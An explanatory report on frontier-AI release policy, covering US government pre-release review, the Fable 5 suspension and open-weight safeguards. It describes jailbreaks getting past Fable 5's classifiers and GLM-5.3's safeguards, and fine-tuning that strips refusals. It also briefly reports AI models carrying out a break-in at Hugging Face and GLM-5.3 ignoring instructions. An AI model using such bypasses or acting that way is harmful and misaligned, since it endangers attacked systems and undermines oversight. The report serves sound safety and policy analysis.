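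Large vendors may well be on the right side of that line, since Project Zero's vendors met the 90-day limit almost every time in 2020, although 30 days will be harder. Many volunteer projects probably are not, at least for reports that arrive in bulk. Anthropic's extensions and pacing make more sense for them than one rigid date, but only if Anthropic actually slows its reports to a pace they can handle.

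Pacing reports has a drawback, because the countdown to the deadline starts only when the maintainer receives the report, and someone else could find the flaw before then. A flaw that waits three months in Anthropic's queue and then gets a 30-day deadline may stay unpatched for four months, and a shorter deadline wouldn't reduce the three-month wait.

### How much the head start achieved

Glasswing helped some organisations that had the model, owned the code and employed people to repair it. Mozilla's 271 fixes are the clearest case. Outsiders can't measure how many flaws partners such as Microsoft and Cisco have quietly fixed in their own products, as Cornelißen points out, so the public count understates the total benefit. Some of the benefit didn't require a restricted model, since Claude Security's customers made their 2,100 patches with a generally available one.

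VulnCheck linked 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. In August, Garrity said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws wasn't growing from year to year, even though the number reported had risen sharply. Garrity sees this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it may also be that patches arrived in time or that attackers already had enough easier targets. The 442 also include only publicly recorded flaws, whereas the danger that Glasswing was meant to reduce comes mostly from flaws that are still unpatched.

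For open-source software, the head start has so far led to many more flaws being found than fixed. The 75 patches for high and critical flaws in the first six weeks covered about 2% of the 3,873 such flaws that Anthropic projected in May. Even if all 629 patches in November had been for flaws that serious, they would have covered only 16% of that projection. A released patch also protects users only after they install it.

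Meanwhile, other developers were catching up, with GPT-5.5 released in April and the downloadable GLM-5.3 in August. Maintainers therefore had, at best, a few months with less competition from attackers, although these releases don't prove that attackers had a full substitute for Mythos by then. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unpatched in November.

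## Government review before release

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic itself chose which defenders would get a head start. Since June 2026, the US government has also influenced who gets the most capable American models first and when everyone else can use them.

American and British officials had already been testing models before release, with the developers' consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. These agreements left out some leading developers and didn't provide for telling the public about the tests. In May 2026 the department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New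 frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Britain's AISI and US officials also helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and computer security. Section 3, on the release of new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, working with other officials, 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary review.

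The test is a classified benchmark of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Only cyber capabilities matter, so a model that was dangerous solely because of its skill in biology would not be covered.

Under the voluntary review, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's secrets. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", which get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

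The 30 days come before release to those partners, not to the public. If the government used the full period and the partners then had exclusive access for another 30 days, the public would wait 60 days from the start of the review. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' exclusive access can last. An unsigned draft gave the government 90 days, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

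The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate their searches for software flaws and decide which patches to distribute first. This could spare maintainers some of the duplicate reports they receive, but it doesn't provide more people to write patches.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, so it doesn't limit agencies' powers under other laws, and the Department of Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

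### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the Department of Commerce had imposed national security export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

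According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By the marginal-risk test, the behaviour in Amazon's report added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

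The government might still have worried that the bypass could unlock more of the abilities that Fable shares with Mythos, but Anthropic says it came nowhere near doing so. As a safety margin, the company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it says Amazon's technique got only requests within that margin past them. Outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of attacks.

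This evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in getting the model back. The company also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", both before and after the changes Anthropic made in response. If this is true, the department had restricted a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly.

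Anthropic's main change was a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the decision.

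Anthropic also promised the government more access to future models and their safeguards before release, along with staff and computing power for testing. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the scale's four criteria is how much more an attacker can do with a jailbreak than with existing tools, the comparison Anthropic had relied on in June.

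### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. A source told Axios that they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

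The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which companies were taking part, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer. It wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI accepted the limits because it thought they were the best way to reach a wide release within weeks.

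That release came 13 days later, on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI considered the most powerful version, Sol, better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. If that was right, the delay may have briefly held back more defensive than offensive work.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily broadcast a document just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended briefings.

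In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either. Officials would hold a model in a high-security environment during the review and log who used it. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what the public will get, but leaves less time to fix problems.

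Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but the White House did not let companies scan or photograph the final version. A month later, Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026) reported that even companies that had seen it were working largely from memory. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Companies that had not been briefed knew even less, and Semafor reported fears in the industry that they would stay out of the scheme as a result.

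Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records and sued for them. The government handed over 132 pages, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described as only a very partial disclosure. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether companies could share covered models with foreign governments. This matters to AISI because it can test an American model before release only if the developer is free to provide it.

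The reviews went ahead without a public text. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the review of the company's Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI released Astra within days, although it was the first model to reach the company's highest category of cyber risk. By December none of the June restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 remained, and both companies had released newer models.

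### The security case

The argument for review begins with what the models can do. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) points out that they can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help. A developer profits from launching early, while other people bear most of the harm from an attack, which is a good reason for someone else to check the developer's judgement. Review also gives agencies time to examine a model before attackers have it. The Congressional Research Service compares such review with the oversight of other dual-use technology, such as lasers and aircraft electronics.

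In its protest against the June order, Anthropic still agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a law to establish a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

Thirty days is a short time to strengthen defences, given how slowly maintainers patched the flaws that Glasswing found. The Congressional Research Service also warns that a voluntary scheme may miss important models if developers decline to take part, and that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

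Models can also cause harm before release. OpenAI confirmed that its models had carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its models, according to Fortune (2026). The framework has no process for reporting such incidents publicly, although transparency laws in California and the EU require some reports to regulators.

### Is it licensing?

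The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". It accepts that no single step created a licence, but the government had taken one company's models offline, persuaded another to limit a launch, and then given the second company permission to go ahead. Conner, who wrote this article and the later one in Lawfare, thinks OpenAI could hardly have ignored what had just happened to Anthropic.

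Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before the Fable order, so fear of a similar order can't explain all of its cooperation. That fear better explains why OpenAI accepted stricter limits than it had expected.

Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permits unless it relied on an existing statute, which the order doesn't do, or Congress passed a new one. Export controls have a separate legal basis. The June order formally restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so everyone lost access to the models. With that power, the government may not need a licensing law to persuade developers to comply with its requests.

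Critics on the right made the same charge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary system of preapproval, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor it was a "de facto licensing regime". Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, thought officials had overreacted to predictable risks because they had not hired the experts they needed. He told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

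The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy cite national security and say the framework is still changing. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that the government may have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but no good reason to hide how the programme works. Chilson's distinction seems right. A published test could help developers train a model to score below the threshold, or show attackers which abilities most concern the NSA. Publishing the deadlines, the grounds for a delay and the way to appeal would carry much less risk.

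Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model by default. That would have helped OpenAI but not Anthropic, whose model was already on sale when the government acted. Conner suggests that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

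The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is more concerned with the NSA, which both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the evidence before agencies make the final decision. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Without published criteria, a hospital or bank that doesn't get early access can't tell whether it was unqualified or overlooked.

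The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release, though The Daily Signal reported that in August the administration was considering extending it to them. Conner wants any restriction on open models to also be subject to disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. The exclusion spares small developers a burden, but it leaves open releases, the only kind that nobody can reverse, outside the framework.

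## Publishing model weights

Developers of open models have to do most of their safety work before anyone can download the weights.

Most of the safeguards on a hosted model do not apply to a downloaded copy. When Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it described three layers of defence: screening requests to its API, checking the purpose of a task while the model worked on it, and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The company said that only the last layer would still work once the weights were open, according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报.

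The remaining layer, safety training, is fragile too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make safety training resist tampering and found that a few hundred steps of further training could consistently undo them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports the same weakness in unlearning, which is meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. A careful developer therefore assumes someone will remove the refusals and asks what the model could do without them.

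### Testing the worst version

OpenAI studied the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity, and tested the result. Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had instead reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests.

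OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions behind the test: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the "High" level of danger in the company's safety framework, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

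The imagined attacker had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI used its own best training methods, which few real attackers could match. Further training nearly eliminated the model's refusals of unsafe requests without weakening its general abilities. For biology, OpenAI also trained the model to use a web browser and to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text.

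The biology training worked better. OpenAI's closed model o3, which was rated below "High", served as a baseline. The worst-case model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. On four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was still worse than human experts at debugging protocols.

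The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 remained ahead. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

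OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" in either field, and the company released the weights. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small but warned that a series of small steps could still lead to a dangerous model.

The test may have underestimated the worst case, because the training sets were small, the tools were simple and the cybersecurity exercises included no unknown flaws in real software. But the comparison with rival open models may have overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave only its own model the malicious training. The rivals could probably have scored higher with the same training.

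A worst-case test also becomes outdated, since the weights stay public while methods for improving them get better. And a small laboratory may not be able to afford to simulate an attacker with a million-dollar budget. When Wallace and colleagues published their own test, they described the procedure in outline, reasoning that this would give attackers little help, and kept the modified weights private.

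### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

If a worst-case test goes badly, the developer needs a safeguard more durable than refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tried removing dangerous material from the data before training. They reasoned that an attacker can easily restore knowledge that safety training has only suppressed, but has to teach the model anything it never learned.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. A program first searched every document for blocked terms such as "pathogen" and passed those with fewer than two, which made up about 92% of the main training set. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then review the rest and return harmless biology to the training set. This two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The researchers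 also tried a cruder version that removed everything the first stage flagged, which was 8.4% of the main set.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that is close to what someone making a biological weapon would need. The test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

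The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

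An attack of ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable training data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous data would require rarer expertise. Nobody yet knows how much of that data an attacker would need.

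A user can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about biological threats. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, though a person could find them too. Adding circuit breaking to the filter stopped the models from using supplied passages this way, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

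OpenAI had also tried limiting biological data when it trained gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous text and roughly halving several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not halved the data. Half of a large collection may teach a model nearly as much as the whole, so this result doesn't contradict the success of the much more thorough filter used by O'Brien and colleagues. But they worked with small models that had no chat training, and a larger model may be better at inferring the missing information from the rest of its training data.

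Filtering training data seems to work better for removing precise facts than for preventing behaviour. Models trained without toxic text don't reliably resist producing it, and some were easier to manipulate than models trained on it. Hacking ability may also be hard to filter out, because it depends on programming skills that developers want to keep. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model's cyber ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected during fine-tuning. Filtering the original training text would not have removed what the model learned later.

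### Putting dual-use knowledge in removable parts

Filtering training data denies vaccine researchers the same knowledge it denies attackers. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but training even one leading model is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposed a way to get several models from one training run. The company AE Studio developed the method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), with Anthropic.

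In ordinary training, each piece of text can adjust weights throughout the network, so knowledge of virology ends up mixed with everything else. GRAM adds a separate module for each dual-use subject, and text on that subject updates only that module. The developer can later switch the module off, or delete it before publishing the weights. The developer could still offer the complete model to vetted users through a hosted service. With four modules, one training run can produce models with 16 different combinations of knowledge.

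*Modular pretraining enables access control*, another account of the work, describes two experiments. In the first, the researchers trained a 26-million-parameter model on synthetic children's stories and gave some story topics their own modules. Switching off a topic's module had much the same effect as training a model without those stories. In the second, they trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. By changing which modules were active, they could match any of five models trained on differently filtered data. LoRA, an established way of adding small sets of weights to a model, also kept the dual-use knowledge separate.

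The largest model in the research had five billion parameters, compared with 320 billion for GLM-5.3. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used the method in any model it sells and isn't sure it ever will. According to AE Studio, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still cited the method as promising in the company's July 2026 statement on open weights.

Even if GRAM works at full scale, deleting a module protects at best as well as good filtering does. Users could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, and attackers could try to train it back in. The method also depends on sorting the training text correctly, because the main network can learn from any virology text that the developer mislabels as general science. A very capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related subjects.

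### What a licence can enforce

A developer can also publish weights under a licence that forbids harmful uses, as BigScience did with BLOOM. To enforce the ban, the developer has to learn about the misuse, identify the user and find a court with jurisdiction over them. This is feasible when the user is a company that sells a product built on the model, because the company is identifiable and has customers and money to lose. A ban may also give a hosting site grounds to remove a harmful modified copy.

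A licence does little against a criminal who runs the model privately, or against a foreign state. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly prohibited this. Even against a known user, some legal claims are uncertain because the copyright status of weights is unsettled.

Commercial terms are easier to enforce because they apply to visible companies. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.AI's licence closely follows the MIT licence, a short text that allows almost any use, but adds one clause that applies above $10 billion. Only a very large business could meet that threshold, and it would be easy to identify. The MIT licence does not forbid using a model for hacking.

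### The EU's exemptions for open models

The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on providers of open-source models. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. The Act waives both duties for providers that publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. If these providers are based outside the EU, they also don't have to appoint a representative there. Like all providers, they still need a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of their training content.

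These exemptions don't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Providers of such models, open or not, must test them, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. By a common estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, training each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations, roughly 1/440 of the threshold.

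A separate exemption covers complete AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they fall under the Act's rules on banned practices, high-risk uses or transparency.

The exemption's condition on licences is awkward because a licence that bans dangerous uses may not count as open source. A developer that adds such a ban could therefore have to produce more documentation than one that allows every use. This makes no difference for the largest models, which lose the exemption whatever their licence.

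A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release. It recommends that their developers focus on safeguards before publication, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model. The French company Mistral, which publishes many of its weights, reportedly signed up early.

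### What developers test and disclose

China's Z.AI, DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen) have published weights for some of their strongest models. OpenAI and Google have published weights for smaller models while keeping their best ones closed. Meta published the weights for its Llama 4 models in 2025.

Developers disclose very different amounts of safety testing. OpenAI's worst-case study is unusually detailed. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta had released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment of the models against its own safety framework, which didn't commit it to publishing one. Mistral had a policy for moderating inputs but no tests of dangerous capabilities. One company could therefore publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

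Z.AI reported no cybersecurity results for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. CAISI supplied some in its own assessment, but finished it on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the weights became publicly available. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI published cybersecurity scores at launch, then released the weights on 25 August, three days before its announced delay was due to end. The scores measure how well the released version performs, but not what a well-equipped attacker could turn it into, which Z.AI's own framework with Concordia AI recommends testing.

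Outsiders have produced useful evidence about Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026, and AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Thinking on biology tests, but it did not maliciously fine-tune these rival models, so its figures for them are not worst-case estimates. Outsiders also cannot learn from such tests what Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba checked before release, or what result would have made them stop the release.

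### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that the model could build complete, working attacks without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview, according to 证券时报, in 56. They also used GLM-5.3 to find an unknown flaw in a browser and confirmed in an isolated environment that an attack on it worked.

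Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview from the public. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 slightly further behind the best closed models on a broader set of cyber tests.

Anthropic mainly criticised GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.AI had released the model without "meaningful safeguards" and had significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious users, though they acknowledged that defenders could also benefit.

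Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in showing that closed models are safer, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. CAISI had already judged it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

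GLM-5.3 was still weaker than Anthropic's newer models. In Z.AI's own test, it completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen.

Safeguards are harder to compare fairly than capabilities, because Claude's protection includes classifiers that run on Anthropic's servers, and a downloaded model has no equivalent that its user can't switch off. The difference matters to an attacker choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that Z.AI trained its model carelessly. Even if GLM-5.3 had refused every request in Anthropic's tests, someone with the weights could have trained the refusals away. Z.AI would have had to leave the capability out or keep the weights closed to offer much more protection.

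证券时报 responded to the report that GLM-5.3 did have safety mechanisms and that Z.AI had delayed the weights to strengthen them. The reply is accurate about the launch, but two of the three safety layers protect only the hosted version. The newspaper also cited Z.AI's figure that 100 security companies had connected GLM models to their products and work within a month. This is good evidence of demand from defenders, but not of how many flaws they have fixed.

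*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given a similar warning in August about open models with hacking skills close to the best available.

### Cheap models in real attacks

In June, security researchers were already worried that GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking cheaper and easier, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

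By November there was evidence from actual attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency found no new methods, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

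That is a change from 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no successful attacks with open models, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from open weights. The increase began soon after GLM-5.3's release, but some attackers were using resold access and might have used it more if no good open model had existed.

### How China weighs openness against control

The Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights if it wanted to. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

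In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", and some observers took this as a commitment to open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was that AI must remain secure and controllable, and the speech ended with a call for better protection against loss of control. The phrase about openness also goes back to a 2017 plan that predates today's language models. China's 2023 rules for generative AI likewise give development and security equal emphasis. They apply to both open and closed models, but focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for dangerous capabilities.

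Publishing model weights has brought China several advantages. It puts Chinese technology into products around the world, may win customers for Chinese cloud services, and attracts investors and talented staff to young companies. US chip controls leave these companies short of computing power, so they struggle to serve many users while also training new models. Releasing the weights eases that problem because other people can run the models on their own machines. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices.

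Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will act when open models start to help political dissidents. A dissident could run a model privately, but would need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run the most capable ones at full capacity. They would then have to reach the public through platforms that check identities and monitor users.

Webster considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. In July, a British and American assessment had rated the hacking abilities of recent Chinese models as significantly behind those of the leading models, which may help explain why officials had not yet intervened. Webster wrote this on 17 August. Eight days later, Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, a release the government also let go ahead.

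## Sharing datasets and benchmarks

Leaving hazardous text out of a model's training data gives limited protection if an attacker can download the same text elsewhere and fine-tune the model on it. Decisions about publishing data therefore matter even to developers who never release a dataset.

Datasets can contain medical records, copyrighted books, illegal images or laboratory measurements that would help someone design a dangerous virus, and the people who appear in them often never agreed to be included. As with model weights, copies remain in circulation after a dataset is withdrawn. People also crop the pictures, add labels or train a model on them, then publish the result under another name.

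### Describing the data

The mildest measure is to tell users what they are getting. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a description of its operating characteristics and test results. A dataset's datasheet explains why its makers built it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, and which uses they recommend. If the data concerns people, the datasheet also covers whether they knew it was being collected and whether it came directly from them, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025).

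*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that public datasets' documentation was most complete on uses and least complete on collection and processing, which it often didn't cover at all. Problems are most likely to start at these stages, and someone checking a dataset for private or illegal material needs to know what happened in them.

### Terms of use and gated downloads

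Many datasets come with terms that allow only non-commercial research. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) points out that dataset creators can't enforce such terms once other people have the files.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied the licensing of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of face photographs with a non-commercial licence. Of the 21 code repositories they found offering such models, three repeated the restriction and 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. A company that trained its own product on the photographs would fairly clearly have broken the dataset's licence, but it could download a model from one of those 18 repositories and get much the same result. Peng and colleagues suggest that dataset licences state explicitly what people may do with models trained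 on the data.

A gated download makes people identify themselves and accept conditions before they get the files. Some gates are only a form, while others have a person read each request. *An Ethical Highlighter* recommends individual review for sensitive data, with the makers refusing requests that don't match the dataset's purpose. A gate also gives the makers a list of people to warn if a problem turns up later. But approved users can still pass on copies, as they can with gated weights.

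### Bringing the analysis to the data

Medical researchers use a stricter arrangement called a trusted research environment, in which the data never leaves its keeper's computers. An approved researcher submits a program that runs on the real records, and a checker reviews the results before releasing them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenSAFELY in England, the SAIL Databank in Wales and a US collection of COVID-19 records as evidence that such systems can serve many researchers and still support useful analysis.

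Training a large AI model this way is harder because it needs far more computing power than statistical work does, and the trained model may memorise some of the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid researchers to take the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous material out of the environment. Researchers could still publish findings from such a model, but other laboratories could not download it to check them.

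### LAION-5B

The best-known withdrawal of a dataset is that of LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion images on the public web, published by the German nonprofit LAION. Each entry had a link, a caption and a few computed values, including an estimate of how likely the image was to be sexually explicit. The list didn't include the images themselves, so anyone who wanted to train a model on them had to download them from the links. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on images collected this way.

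In 2023 someone who suspected that the dataset included illegal material, and had failed to get anyone to act, approached the Stanford Internet Observatory. David Thiel, its chief technologist, began an investigation in September. People had long traded anecdotes about abuse images in the dataset, but no one had measured the problem, partly because the law forbids people to go looking for such images. Thiel explained to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, how the team stayed within the law:

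1. It picked out the entries most likely to be illegal, using the dataset's own scores for explicit content.
2. It sent those links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The team didn't have to download anything.
3. It passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could lawfully look at them and remove false alarms.
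4. It searched the dataset for entries resembling the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.
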